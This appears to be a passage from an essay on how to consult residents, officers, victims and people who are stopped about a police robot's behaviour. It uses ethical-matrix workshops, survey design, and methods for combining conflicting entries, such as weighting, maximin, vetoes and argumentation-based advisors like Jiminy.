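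The officers in China judged a robot that meets a suspicious person in a dark alley, not one that follows someone who has left a scene. An officer who has just watched that video has little reason to consider that the person might be a neighbour. Similarly, Cooney and colleagues asked people whether they accepted a "defender" who helped "the person being attacked". That wording suited their animations, in which everyone could see who had started the fight, but a police robot that arrives at an emergency call usually doesn't know who started it.

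General questions can mislead too. In the CENTRIC survey, 61.3 per cent of people supported police use of AI, nearly as many as accepted the most popular of the 32 scenarios. A police chief could not use that figure as evidence of support for a patrol robot, because it measures support for police use of AI in general.

People also care who makes the decision. In the same survey, 54.9 per cent trusted police to use AI to support their decisions, but only 36.0 per cent trusted AI to make decisions by itself. If a survey asks whether "the robot" should follow someone, some respondents will imagine an officer at the controls and others a machine acting alone. The organisers need to specify which they mean, even if they think the robot should behave the same way in both cases.

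Organisers can measure the effect of their wording by giving two versions of a question to randomly chosen halves of the sample. One half could read that the robot "follows a suspect leaving the scene" and the other that it "follows a person whom nobody has accused of anything". If support is much higher in the first group, people's views depend on whether they presume guilt. The organisers could then ask everyone about a call in which nobody yet knows whether the person is guilty.

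### Asking the same person again

People do not always give the same answer when they are asked an identically worded question again. In their kidney studies, Boerstler and colleagues showed people 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six pairs in every session, three meant to be easy and three hard, and shuffled the patients' sides and the order of their features so that people would be less likely to recognise them. The larger study recruited 82 people, of whom 52 answered enough questions to be included.

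On average, participants chose the same patient at least 99 per cent of the time on the easy pairs and between 86 and 88 per cent of the time on the hard ones. Only 5 of the 52 never changed their minds about any repeated pair. If someone picks the same patient 86 per cent of the time, and her answers on different days are independent, she will contradict herself about a quarter of the time when asked the same question twice.

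Haste does not seem to be why people sometimes departed from their usual choice. On one hard pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. Accidental selections do not explain much either, because a box asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time.

People were less consistent when the weights estimated for each person gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that many of the changed answers were close calls. Part of this link may be an artefact, because the researchers estimated the weights partly from the same answers.

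They also built a separate model of each person from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. With one type of model, the models from two of the same person's sessions agreed on 80 per cent of pairs on average. Models of two different people agreed on 73 per cent, but the comparison is not exact because these models used all of each person's sessions. A simulated participant who applied fixed rules perfectly reached only 89 per cent, because 60 answers are too few to reveal a rule completely. Even allowing for that, a single session is an unreliable basis for programming a machine to act on someone's behalf.

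The experiment was about kidneys, and nobody appears to have repeated it with police robots. People who have never thought about a robot following someone might be even less consistent. Individual changes of mind may cancel out in a large survey, though Boerstler and colleagues did not measure how stable the group totals were. Such changes are less likely to cancel out among the dozen people who might speak for one row of the matrix.

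An easy precaution is to ask each participant again, two weeks later, about three or four of the hardest cases. If many people switch, the organisers should record that the group is undecided about those cases. A resident has not really endorsed policy A if the model's predicted probability that they will choose it is only 55 per cent.

### First reactions and informed views

Some changes of mind are improvements because they come from learning relevant facts. A resident who opposes the robot because she thinks it carries a weapon may change her view when she learns that it doesn't. Another may support it until he learns how long the police would keep the video. Organisers usually want to know both what people think at first and what they would think if they knew more.

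It is hard to tell how far information changes people's views about police robots. Chen and colleagues found that officers who reported more knowledge of AI and more training in it were more supportive of both robots. Knowledge may have reassured them, or officers who already liked the technology may have chosen to learn about it. Officers who felt that their organisation backed AI training were also more supportive, perhaps because they were better prepared or because they sensed what their superiors wanted to hear.

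Whoever gives participants information can also influence the result, as Oakland's police chief could have done with his claim about drones and the use of force. The organisers should therefore draw the briefing from several sources, including critics of the robot, and state what is unknown. They could also show participants the robot, since many will not know how loud it is or how close "20 metres behind" feels.

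The people running the consultation should keep participants' first answers as well as their later ones. If half the participants discuss the robot before ranking the options a second time, and the other half rank them twice without discussion, the difference between the groups will show how much the discussion mattered. Participants can then explain any change in their own words, which helps distinguish someone who changed her mind because of a new fact from someone who got tired of arguing with a sergeant.

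### Talking about the police

People who fear arrest may not speak freely in front of that sergeant, so his presence is a problem for every group method. Holding sessions without police helps only if participants believe officers will not see the recording. An organisation outside the police should therefore run the sessions, store the answers without names and tell participants beforehand what it might have to disclose to a court.

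Officers may also be afraid to speak openly. Chen and colleagues' survey was anonymous and voluntary, but the invitation went out through internal police chat groups. An officer who thinks the robot is a waste of money might hesitate to say so through a link he received at work, even if the promise of confidentiality was sincere.

A person's history with the police can also change what a scenario means to them. Someone who has never been stopped may picture a robot keeping its distance, while someone who has been searched many times may picture the officers who will arrive a minute later. In the CENTRIC survey, 11.2 per cent of respondents said they belonged to a group that the police discriminate against. If 80 per cent of that group rejected a robot and 70 per cent of everyone else accepted it, 64 per cent of all respondents would still accept it.

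Organisers should therefore report separately the answers of people whom police have stopped, and recruit enough of them to produce reliable figures. CENTRIC also recorded whether people had been victims of crime, which would help with the row for callers and victims. Neither question covers whether police have ever stopped the respondent, so a survey about the robot would have to ask, preferably after people have judged the scenarios, because a reminder of a bad stop could affect their answers.

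### A method for each row

The four rows need different methods because the people in them have different things to lose by answering.

| Row | Main method | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| People who are stopped or suspected | Small deliberations without police, with private interviews for those who prefer them | Their reasons for walking away matter more than a percentage, and a city-wide survey would reach few of them |
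| Residents and bystanders | A scenario survey, followed by deliberation in a varied group | There are many of them, and their views may differ from one district to the next |
| Officers | Anonymous pairwise choices, followed by discussion among officers of the same rank | They know many such calls, and nobody has to contradict a superior in public |
| Callers and victims | An individual version of the design game, or an interview | They can set conditions for following someone without describing what happened to them in front of strangers |

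Pairwise choices suit officers better than they suit people who have been stopped. An officer can compare two realistic calls quickly because she has attended hundreds, and the weights inferred from her choices may reveal a pattern she has never put into words. A man who objects to the robot following anyone would have to choose repeatedly between two versions of what he opposes. If the organisers use pairs with him at all, he should be able to reject both options.

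Victims may need more time than other participants because their priorities may change after the incident. A woman whose attacker has just left may want the robot to follow him at any cost, but a month later she may care more that it stayed with her until someone came. Both answers are valid, so the organisers could interview her twice, with her consent, and record when she gave each one.

The deliberations and interviews should come before the survey, because a survey can test only the options its designers have thought of. For example, several people who have been stopped may say they would mind the robot less if it told them they were free to go. The organisers can then ask a thousand residents, and the officers who would have to work with the robot, about that version.

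## How does a stated position become a cell entry?

Forty interviews can fill several hundred pages, but the matrix for the emergency call has only twelve cells. Somebody has to decide which cell each position belongs in and summarize it in a line or two, even though people in the same row will not all want the same thing.

### The procedure in Mepham's manual

In their manual, Mepham and colleagues expect organisers to bring a draft matrix to a one- or two-day workshop. Starting about three months earlier, the organisers define the technology and the question, choose the rows, and write the requirement for each cell, which the manual calls its specification. They send participants a briefing on the technology and the method at least two weeks before the workshop.

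At the workshop, experts present the evidence and take questions. Participants then go through the cells over several sessions, discuss how the technology would affect each group, and can revise their early answers. Afterwards the organisers analyse the discussion and send each participant a transcript and a draft report. Anyone who thinks the organisers have taken a comment out of context can say so before the final report, which is due about a month after the workshop.

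This check is especially important for a police robot, because a man who spent an hour describing how officers searched him may find his account reduced to five words in the matrix. Mepham and colleagues would send the transcripts by post, but that does not help someone who was afraid to give an address. He could instead read the draft at the law centre or community group that put him in touch with the organisers.

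The manual offers two versions of the workshop. In the top-down version, the organisers write the specifications, and participants interpret them and add qualifications. In the bottom-up version, participants settle the specifications themselves before they assess anything, and the organisers defer to the majority. The top-down version is quicker and keeps the discussion focused, but the organisers can steer the result through the specifications they write. For example, if they write "a safe arrest" in the wellbeing cell for people who are stopped, they have already assumed that there will be an arrest. The bottom-up version is more democratic, but Mepham and colleagues warn that participants who misunderstand the method could use it to justify a partisan view.

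### Describing what is at stake and judging it

Mepham and colleagues separate ethical analysis from ethical evaluation. During analysis, participants record how the technology affects each group under each principle. During evaluation, they decide how much each effect matters and whether the technology is acceptable overall.

A police chief and a public defender could both accept the statement "The person cannot tell whether the robot is following them or going the same way", which belongs to analysis. They might well disagree about whether "Following is a serious infringement of the person's freedom", which belongs to evaluation. If the two statements share a cell, a reader cannot tell whether the chief disputes the facts or thinks they matter less. Some users of the matrix decide how important each cell is before they look at any effects, while others wait until the end, and the manual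 allows either.

Factual entries can be disputed too. Suppose the police report that 30 per cent of people who leave a scene turn out to be suspects. The figure means little unless readers know whether "suspect" covers everyone officers later questioned. Mepham and colleagues want doubts about the evidence, including doubts about whoever supplied it, to appear in the same cell as the evidence.

### Two workshops on modified salmon

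Kaiser, Millar and colleagues (2007), in *Developing the Ethical Matrix as a Decision Support Framework*, tried both versions on the farming of genetically modified salmon. In Edinburgh, nine experts in fields such as marine biology, fish welfare and regulation spent a day with a ready-made matrix. In Oslo, ten members of the public, chosen from 70 people who answered a newspaper advertisement, met on two days and wrote much of their own matrix.

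The Oslo organisers had already split wellbeing into two columns, increased benefits and reduced harm. The participants changed autonomy to dignity. They added a row for researchers and considered one for future generations, but decided to include future generations in the row for consumers. They wrote only "Undefined" in the cell for researchers under fairness, which is more useful than a blank because it shows that the group had reached the cell. On the second day the organisers offered a completed table of consequences, but the participants chose to work out their own.

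They found the columns hard to apply. They spent much of the discussion on what "increased benefits" and "reduced harm" meant, and they were not sure that food safety was the right entry for reduced harm to consumers. They said they might have changed more of the rows and columns with more time. The Edinburgh experts all thought the matrix had helped, but they complained of too little time and of gaps in their own knowledge, and they wanted a wider range of people to take part.

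The Oslo group was somewhat sceptical about biotechnology at first but ended with a more favourable view of the salmon. Kaiser and colleagues think the matrix helped people to set aside preconceived ideas. But the briefing papers or the discussion could have had the same effect, and there was no comparison group. All four researchers also helped to write the manual, so they were assessing their own tool. A police force might like a workshop to make sceptics more favourable to its robot, which is a good reason to have someone else write the briefing papers.

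### Scientists filling in other people's rows

*Facilitating Ethical Reflection Among Scientists Using the Ethical Matrix* (Jensen, Forsberg and colleagues, 2011) describes five workshops for a European research network on genetics and disease in farm animals. Nearly everyone at the first four was a scientist from a university or the breeding industry. Each workshop split into two groups, which received a matrix with six rows and empty cells. Animals in experiments bear the suffering and animals on farms are supposed to benefit, so they had separate rows.

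The groups changed the table as they worked. One group discussing hardier hens split the industry into breeding organisations and egg producers, and split consumers into those in rich countries and those worldwide. Different groups also put related concerns in different cells, which made the finished tables hard to compare. The same could happen if officers and people they have stopped fill in matrices at separate meetings, so the organisers would need a written rule for which cell a concern belongs in, such as a complaint about filming.

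Of the 44 participants who returned a feedback form, 42 said the matrix had helped their discussion. That figure probably overstates its usefulness a little, because at one workshop only 35 per cent returned the form. Some participants found particular cells unclear, such as justice for the environment. The group discussing hens wrote in that cell that "justice already calls for balancing concerns, rather than just identifying them". It is hard to describe what is fair to one group without comparing that group with others, so the fairness column tends to bring evaluation into the analysis.

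Jensen and colleagues found no obvious self-interest in what the scientists wrote for other groups, and the scientists spoke openly about the suffering of research animals. Representatives of farming and animal-welfare organisations joined the fifth workshop. One of its two groups raised the animals' integrity, which had not come up in any of the scientists' own workshops. The scientists had paid more attention to developing countries and to suffering caused by badly designed research.

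Jensen and colleagues conclude that a group of experts can reflect usefully on ethics without outsiders present, and may speak more freely. But when the exercise leads to a decision that affects other people, they want those people to take part. A matrix for a police robot leads to such a decision. Officers might learn a lot from trying to fill in the row for people they stop, but the city should not use their version.

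### One statement in three forms

A man whom police have stopped several times might tell an interviewer, "I'd sooner they never sent the robot. If it has to be there, it shouldn't come after me when I walk off, because the last time I waited I got searched in front of my daughter. If somebody's been hurt, that's different." His answer could go into the autonomy cell as a requirement, an expected effect or a score.

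| Kind of entry | What the cell would contain | Keeps | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The robot does not follow a person who leaves, unless someone has been hurt | What he wants and his condition | His reason, how strongly he feels, and his wish for no robot |
| Expected effect | People whom police have searched before feel hunted when the robot follows them | Part of his reason | What he wants, his condition, how strongly he feels, and his wish for no robot |
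| Score | −2 for following | Roughly how strongly he objects | His reason, his condition, and his wish for no robot |

An expected effect is useful because somebody can check it, for instance by asking people how they felt when a robot followed them. But a police chief could agree with the whole entry above and still send the robot after the person affected, because the entry describes a harm and contains no demand.

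The lowest possible score is −2, so a man who finds the robot unpleasant and a woman who would never call the police again might both choose it. If "no robot" is among the options, the man might give −2 to following, −1 to holding position, 0 to withdrawing and +2 to sending no robot, which would show that he would most prefer no robot.

Cotton (2009), in *Evaluating the ‘Ethical Matrix’ as a Radioactive Waste Management Deliberative Decision-Support Tool*, objects to a similar shortcut suggested by another researcher, in which each group sends a spokesperson to present its case and the audience then marks every principle as upheld, violated or unaffected. Collating the marks would give a verdict. Cotton calls this voting on a matrix that other people have drawn up, and points out that one spokesperson may not be able to represent a group with diverse interests.

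Requirements are the best choice for the police robot, because the city will eventually have to turn the entries into limits on what the robot does. Each requirement should be specific enough that an observer could tell if the robot broke it. A matrix for the Norwegian fishing industry, reproduced in the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *Methods for ethical assessment*, lists "respect for their occupation" as one requirement for fishermen, but almost any policy could be said to meet that.

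The organisers can keep most of the information that a requirement leaves out. They can write the man's entry in two parts, "first choice: no robot; otherwise it does not follow a person who leaves, unless someone has been hurt", and put his score beside it. Mepham and colleagues suggest giving each participant a code. If the organisers add the man's code to his entry, a reader can look up his reason in the transcript without learning his name.

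### A constructed matrix for the emergency call

The following matrix applies this form to the robot that arrives before the officers. Its entries are invented, and no resident, officer or victim has corrected them, so it shows what a finished matrix could look like but is not evidence of what anyone wants. Kermisch (2018) noted that matrices had proved useful when groups filled them in, but that nobody had thoroughly analysed those filled in by a single researcher.

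| Row | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who are stopped or suspected | The operator does not describe someone to officers as dangerous without saying what they did | They can leave without the robot following, unless the caller has reported a weapon or an injury | Police do not treat leaving as evidence of guilt |
| Residents and bystanders | If an armed person leaves, the robot keeps officers informed of where that person is | The robot does not film through windows, and a light shows when its camera is on | The force uses the same criteria for sending the robot in every district |
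| Officers | Before they arrive, they learn whether the robot has seen a weapon or an injured person | They can depart from what the operator advises once they see the scene themselves | The force does not discipline them for reasonable reliance on a misleading picture |
| Callers and victims | The robot stays with an injured or frightened person until someone arrives | They can tell the robot to move back or stop filming them | They get officers or medical help as quickly as they would have without a robot |

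Each entry needs some interpretation. The "someone" in "until someone arrives" could be an officer, a paramedic or a neighbour, and the participants should say which. They should also decide whether "a weapon" includes a kitchen knife the caller saw on a table. If they leave these questions open, the operator will have to answer them during a call.

Some people also need their own entries. For a person whom the caller describes as suicidal, the entry under autonomy might be "the robot may keep them in view from a distance, with its lights and siren off, until a trained person arrives". For a child, it might be "the robot does not chase them, but the operator immediately tells officers which way they went".

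If the person walks away and the caller has reported neither a weapon nor an injury, the robot should not follow, because following would break the autonomy entry in the first row and no other entry requires it. If the person has a knife and has left someone bleeding on the pavement, the entries conflict. Under the residents' entry, the robot should follow the person with the knife, but under the victim's entry, it should stay with her. As with the dairy hormone, the matrix shows the conflict but doesn't determine which entry should take priority.

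### When ten people in one row disagree

The group of scientists discussing hens also ranked the issues in its table. Four of the six members put the welfare of farm animals first, and the group recorded it as the top priority. But the four who chose this cell disagreed about whether the research would make welfare better or worse. Two worried that farmers would keep hardier hens in worse conditions, while the other two were thinking of the benefits of being hardier.

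A similar split could arise over whether the robot should record, which the constructed matrix leaves open for people who are stopped. Suppose ten people who have been stopped rate "the robot records the encounter" from 0 (unacceptable) to 10 (fully acceptable). Six give it 1 because they fear police will use the video to track them. The other four give it 9 because footage could protect them if an officer lies about what happened.

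The mean is (6 × 1 + 4 × 9) / 10 = 4.2, which suggests a mild dislike that none of them feels. The median, the middle value when the answers are in order, is 1. People did give that answer, but the median would still be 1 if the other four had answered 2 or 10, so their view has no effect on it. A small change in attendance could also change the median a lot. If two of the six had missed the meeting and two more people who want footage had come, it would have been 9.

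Reporting the spread helps a little. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, is 3.9 here, and the largest possible on this scale is 5. Readers can tell from such a large figure that the group is divided, but not why. The bottom-up rule of deferring to the majority does no better than the median. It would put "the robot does not record" in the cell without showing that four people wanted the opposite.

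Part of the problem is that a single rating combines two concerns. Fear of surveillance belongs under autonomy, and protection against a false account belongs under fairness. Putting them in separate cells preserves both, but the robot still has to either record or not record. The organisers can deal with this conflict in three ways.

They can split the row if the six and the four differ in something besides their answers, because Mepham and colleagues require that the technology affect each group in a systematically different way. If most of the six have an insecure immigration status, for example, a recording exposes them to a danger that the others don't face, and they should have their own row. Splitting the row over opinion alone is a mistake, because every disagreement would then create another row, and people who argue more would get more rows.

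When members of a group disagree, the cell can include both positions. It might read "no recording (six of ten, who fear tracking); recording (four of ten, who want evidence)". The manual describes a British study of using microbes and plants to clean up polluted land, which similarly labelled each concern with the groups that raised it. Readers could see that people from industry and from campaign groups both doubted the need for genetically modified organisms, while members of the public wanted researchers to explore them. A cell can also hold two competing requirements. In Cotton's example matrix for a nuclear waste site, the host community is owed compensation, but nobody may use money to tempt a poor community into volunteering. Recording dissent is honest, and it leaves the decision to whoever combines the entries.

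Or they can look for a condition under which both sides would accept recording. The six object to the police having the video, and the four want it to exist, so an entry might say: "The robot records, but an independent office keeps the video. Police can open it only to investigate a complaint or a serious offence at that call. The person filmed can get a copy, and the office deletes the video after 60 days unless someone has asked for it."

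The organisers must put this wording to all ten people, because a compromise the organisers invented is not yet anybody's position. Suppose the six now give it 6 and the four give it 8. The mean of 6.8 is a fair summary this time, since everyone is close to it. But one of the six might stay at 1 because she doesn't believe any office would refuse the police. Her answer would lower the mean only to 6.3, so her objection needs to appear in the cell beside the condition.

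The organisers can reasonably look for a condition first, since it is the only remedy that can reduce the disagreement, and then record any remaining dissent. They can wait to split the row until they know more about who the dissenters are. If the woman who stayed at 1 is the only one of the ten without legal residence, the organisers should interview more people in her situation before deciding that she is alone in objecting.

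## How are conflicting entries combined?

Suppose a caller heard a fight and saw something in a person's hand, but cannot say whether it was a weapon. Nobody at the scene looks hurt, and the person is walking away from the robot. In the constructed matrix, people who have been stopped do not want the robot to follow unless the caller reported a weapon or an injury, while residents want it to keep track of anyone who leaves armed. Both entries may apply to this call, and the robot cannot satisfy both.

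### Finding the facts and weighing them

Schroeder and Palmer (2003), in *Technology assessment and the 'ethical matrix'*, argue that Mepham's table is very good for finding facts but doesn't help much with weighing them. They follow the philosopher Kurt Baier, who described moral reasoning as finding the relevant facts, weighing them and then deciding. The table's rows and columns help with the first step by prompting questions that people might otherwise miss. For example, farms artificially inseminate turkeys because selective breeding has made it almost impossible for them to mate naturally, and someone who asked only about the birds' welfare might see no problem with this.

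Schroeder and Palmer return to the dairy hormone to show where the matrix stops helping, and they list four findings. Treated cows suffer from various ailments. Farmers with no ethical qualms about the hormone make money from it, while farmers with qualms lose money and may feel forced to use it. That makes three points against the hormone and one in favour, but a simple count ignores how serious each one is. Counting also makes the decision purely consequentialist, meaning that only outcomes matter, although the matrix was meant to reflect other ethical traditions too.

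Users could instead rank the cells, for instance putting harm to people's autonomy above harm to their wellbeing, and both above harm to animals. Schroeder and Palmer doubt that people would ever agree on such a ranking, and it would also favour one moral tradition.

They conclude that the weighing should happen outside the matrix. Stakeholders should discuss the facts in it and, if they still disagree, take a majority vote. This is close to the Food Ethics Council's view of the matrix as an aid to deliberation, so the criticism mainly applies to people who expect the matrix to produce a decision.

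Discussion of conflicting entries must produce a rule long before a police robot responds to a call. Voting is another way to combine entries, and its result depends on who votes.

### One set of scores, three possible winners

Suppose the people in each row discuss the uncertain weapon and then score every option from 0 (unacceptable) to 10 (fully acceptable). The scores below are invented. Each score represents a whole row, so it may hide disagreement within the group. To keep the arithmetic short, the example omits the option of sending no robot.

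| Row | Follow | Hold position | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who are stopped or suspected | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Residents and bystanders | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Officers | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Callers and victims | 9 | 5 | 3 |

Mepham's manual warns against adding such numbers. The next table shows that the same scores can justify any of the three options, depending on the method.

| Rule | Follow | Hold position | Withdraw | Choice |
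|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores, with equal weights | 24 | 23 | 20 | Follow |
| Compare each option's lowest score | 1 | 5 | 2 | Hold position |
| Count people who are stopped twice, then add | 25 | 28 | 29 | Withdraw |
| Split officers into two identical rows, then add | 33 | 29 | 22 | Follow |
| Remove any option that a row scores below 2, then add | Removed | 23 | 20 | Hold position |

### Adding and weighting

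Adding the scores assumes, as utilitarians do, that a gain for one group can make up for a loss to another. The option to follow wins by one point because officers and callers like it enough to outweigh the strong objection of the people the robot would follow. However, a utilitarian would normally count each person equally, rather than each row as this sum does. The residents would then probably decide the matter because there are so many of them, and the robot would hold its position.

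There are good reasons to give extra weight to people who are stopped. They bear the burden of being followed, and they have no authority over the robot. But these reasons do not show that their scores should count exactly twice. If *w* is their weight and every other row has a weight of 1, the totals are:

- follow: 23 + *w*
- hold position: 18 + 5*w*
- withdraw: 11 + 9*w*

Following wins if *w* is below 1.25, holding position wins between 1.25 and 1.75, and withdrawing wins above 1.75. Few people could explain why a group's objection should count 1.2 times as much as anyone else's rather than 1.3 times, yet that difference changes the result from following to holding position.

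The calculation also works in reverse. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) proposes inferring a machine's weights from its behaviour. Its example is a self-driving car trained in the Arizona desert, where collisions are unlikely, and then used in crowded Naples. A driver there who accepts the car's driving style is implicitly giving human life less weight than the designers intended. Similarly, a police chief who looks at the scores above and chooses to follow is acting as if *w* were no more than 1.25, even if he has never thought about weights. The inference fails if he chose for some other reason, such as a belief that officers must always pursue, but residents can still ask him whether he accepts a weight that low.

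Splitting the officers into two rows, perhaps for patrol officers and supervisors, increases the lead of following over holding position from one point to four, even though the call and everyone's opinions are unchanged. If the organisers split people who are stopped into two rows with identical scores, the totals are 25, 28 and 29, the same as if they had doubled that group's weight. They can prevent a split from adding to a group's weight by fixing each group's weight before the scoring and dividing it among any rows they create later.

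### Protecting the worst-off row

The worst-off rule, which decision theorists call maximin, compares only each option's lowest score. Holding position wins because it scores at least 5 in every row. The moral assumption is that gains for people already well served cannot justify making things worse for whoever fares worst.

The usual argument for this comes from Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, recommend the same exercise to people who settle moral trade-offs for robots. They cite experiments by Weidinger and McKee in which people behind such a veil were more likely to favour the worst-off. Participants in a consultation about the police robot could choose a rule without knowing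 whether they would be the caller or the person walking away.

The worst-off rule depends only on each option's lowest score. If people who are stopped raised their score for following to 4, and officers and callers raised theirs to 10, following would lead holding position by 29 points to 23. Holding position would still win under the rule, because its lowest score is 5 and following's is 4.

A milder version gives low scores extra weight without ignoring the others. One way is to add the square roots of the scores, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts more than a rise from 8 to 9. With the original scores, the totals are about 9.2 for following, 9.6 for holding position and 8.6 for withdrawing.

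Both versions account only for how a group fares under this one decision. A woman who has just been attacked might rate "holding position" a 5 and still be much worse off that evening than the man who rates "following" a 1.

### Vetoes

A veto removes any option that scores below an agreed minimum in any row. The moral assumption, which is closer to Kant than to utilitarianism, is that nobody should have to bear certain kinds of treatment, however much others would gain.

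A minimum score of 2 rules out following but leaves both holding position and withdrawing, so the organisers need another rule to choose between them. Weighting all groups equally favours holding position, but doubling the weight given to the scores of people who are stopped would favour withdrawing. Withdrawing also only just meets the minimum, since officers gave it exactly 2.

Officers who knew the minimum could remove the option of withdrawing by giving it a 1. If every group did this to the option it liked least, they would remove both following and withdrawing, and one more veto would leave the robot with no permitted action. The organisers could require a group to give a reason for its veto that the other groups can examine, and agree on a default in case no option remains.

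### Are the scores comparable?

All of these rules assume that a number means the same thing in every row. Adding scores assumes that equal gaps matter equally, so that an officer's move from 6 to 7 counts as much as a resident's. The worst-off rule assumes that the levels match, so that someone who gives an option a 2 fares worse under it than someone who gives it a 3. A veto assumes only that the minimum means the same thing to everyone.

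People may use the scale differently. Suppose the officers hold the same views but avoid extreme numbers, giving scores of 7, 5.5 and 3.5 instead of 9, 6 and 2. The equal-weight totals become 22 for following, 22.5 for holding position and 21.5 for withdrawing. The robot would now hold its position because the officers chose less extreme scores.

The organisers could stretch each row so that its highest score becomes 10 and its lowest becomes 0. Holding position would then win with about 24 points, against 20 for following and 15 for withdrawing. But the residents' mild preference, with scores from 5 to 7, would count as much as the strong preference of people who are stopped, with scores from 1 to 9.

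Rankings avoid the need for a scale. In a Borda count where the lowest total wins, holding position gets 7, following 8 and withdrawing 9. But in a direct choice between following and holding position, with one vote per row, the two options tie 2–2. Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel, which was the reason for asking for scores.

Some values may also have no common scale. Philosophers call such values incommensurable, and Bontempi gives the example of a human life and the cost of a treatment. Even one person who answered consistently might be unable to say how many minutes saved in reaching a victim would justify following an innocent man.

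The organisers can reduce the first problem by describing points on the scale. For example, they could define 0 as "I would avoid calling the police because of this" and 5 as "I would dislike it but accept it". This makes answers easier to compare, though two people who give the same score may still not dislike something equally. The constructed matrix contains requirements but no scores, so the organisers would have to collect the scores separately.

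Holding position wins under several of these methods, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because methods that penalise low scores tend to favour compromises. The organisers should choose a rule before they see any scores, then publish the results the other rules would have given.

### Arguments instead of scores

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) presents a design for software that gives a machine moral advice. The software represents each stakeholder by a set of norms, most of which have the form "if this is the case, do that". It builds arguments from the norms and works out which arguments defeat which. The software can accept an argument if no other argument defeats it, or if all the arguments that defeat it have been rejected.

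The software goes through up to four stages and stops as soon as the duties it has accepted no longer conflict:

1. It considers each stakeholder's arguments separately.
2. It puts everyone's arguments together.
3. It puts the norms themselves together, so that a single argument can use norms from several stakeholders.
4. It applies priority rules that state whose norms prevail in which circumstances.

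In one of the examples, a smart speaker picks up signs of a danger that could kill many people. The law, the user and the manufacturer supply these norms:

| Stakeholder | Norms |
|---|---|
| Law | The speaker should comply with the law. A company doing business in Norway is permitted not to protect users' privacy |
| User | A device that collects data should protect privacy. A device that learns of a grave danger should report it |
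| Manufacturer | If the speaker detects a danger, it should collect data without asking. Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there |

The user has two conflicting norms, and in the model the duty to protect privacy defeats the duty to report. The first stage therefore leaves three positions: the law requires compliance, the user wants privacy and the manufacturer wants data. The model classes these duties as incompatible, so the software goes on to the next stage.

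The software still doesn't produce a single answer, because two combinations of the arguments are consistent. The speaker can collect data and report the danger, or it can protect privacy. Reporting is an option again because the manufacturer's argument for collecting data can defeat the privacy argument that had ruled reporting out.

Combining the norms produces an argument that neither stakeholder's norms could produce alone. The manufacturer's norm establishes that the company does business in Norway, and the law's norm then permits the company not to protect privacy. The model treats permissions as exceptions that override duties, so here the permission overrides both the duty to protect privacy and the duty to collect data without asking. Only one combination remains, and the software therefore advises the speaker to comply with the law and report the danger.

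The result depends on the norms. In the main version of the example, the law has no such permission and instead requires companies to follow the EU's data-protection regulation. Combining the norms then leaves three conflicting combinations instead of two, and the software needs the priority rules. One rule puts the law above the user when there is a grave danger, and another puts the user above the law when there is none.

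### Jiminy and the person who walks away

The same method could be applied to the case of the uncertain weapon. Suppose people who are stopped contribute two norms: the robot should not follow someone who leaves, but it may if the caller has reported a weapon. Suppose also that officers contribute a duty to follow anyone who leaves before the police arrive, and a definition that counts an unidentified object in someone's hand as a reported weapon.

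The two duties conflict in the first two stages. People who are stopped had agreed to an exception for weapons, but the officers decided what counted as a weapon. When the software combines the exception with the officers' definition, the resulting permission defeats these people's objection, and the software recommends following. Everyone would therefore need to agree on such definitions before the software used them.

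This method improves on adding scores because repeating an argument does not strengthen it. A second row of officers with the same norms would not change this recommendation. The software can also explain its advice by showing which arguments defeated which. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) suggests that people may find such explanations easier to follow because they convey a sense of cause and effect.

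A matrix of requirements supplies some of what Jiminy needs. For example, the requirement "The robot does not follow a person who leaves, unless the caller has reported a weapon" is already almost a norm. But the software also needs shared definitions, an agreed set of facts about the call, a list of which duties conflict and a set of priority rules. The matrix shows some of the conflicts but not the priorities. Liao and colleagues assume the priority rules exist and say their source depends on the field.

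An earlier version of the design shows how much such assumptions can matter. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal. The law's argument is for alerting the police, the parents' is for telling only the parents, and the manufacturer's is for protecting its customers' privacy. The teenager could claim medical use, but this defence fails because the home has detected that the smoking is recreational.

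That leaves two consistent positions, calling the police or not calling them. The software chooses between them using a ranking of values that puts legality first, followed by responsibility and privacy. One way of applying the ranking leads the home to call the police, while another produces a tie. If responsibility ranked above legality, the first way would lead the home not to call. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre expect certification authorities to supply the ranking, but they list how to decide it as a challenge for future research. They also warn that a stakeholder who enters norms last, after seeing everyone else's, could have an unfair advantage.

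Since people have to foresee the difficult situations, they could settle each one before the robot goes into service. In an extended abstract also called *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao and colleagues reply that stakeholders can change during a machine's lifetime, and that their design records who supported which decision. A police force that revises its policy once a year could get much of that benefit from a well-kept document. Clashes that appear only after the rules have been written are a separate problem.

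### Confidence in ethical theories

Another approach combines moral theories instead of stakeholders. Someone who is unsure whether utilitarianism or a duty-based theory is right can divide her confidence between them. These shares, called credences, add up to 1. Each theory gives each option a score, and the option with the highest average score, weighted by the credences, wins:

expected choiceworthiness of an option = Σ (credence in each theory × that theory's score for the option)

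For a whole society, each credence can represent the share of people who favour that theory.

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) argues that the credences should change with the situation. Its example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot can deal with only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that could keep dozens of people alive if the blockade continues, and the right contains an unconscious patient.

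The starting credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for duty-based ethics. The robot has little time or computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil give its utilitarian case for saving the insulin a reliability of 0.1. One of their two formulas caps each credence at the reliability of that theory's case, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the left room, the capped values of 0.1 and 0.4 become 0.2 and 0.8. The credences for the right room stay the same, because the robot can easily predict that it would save one patient.

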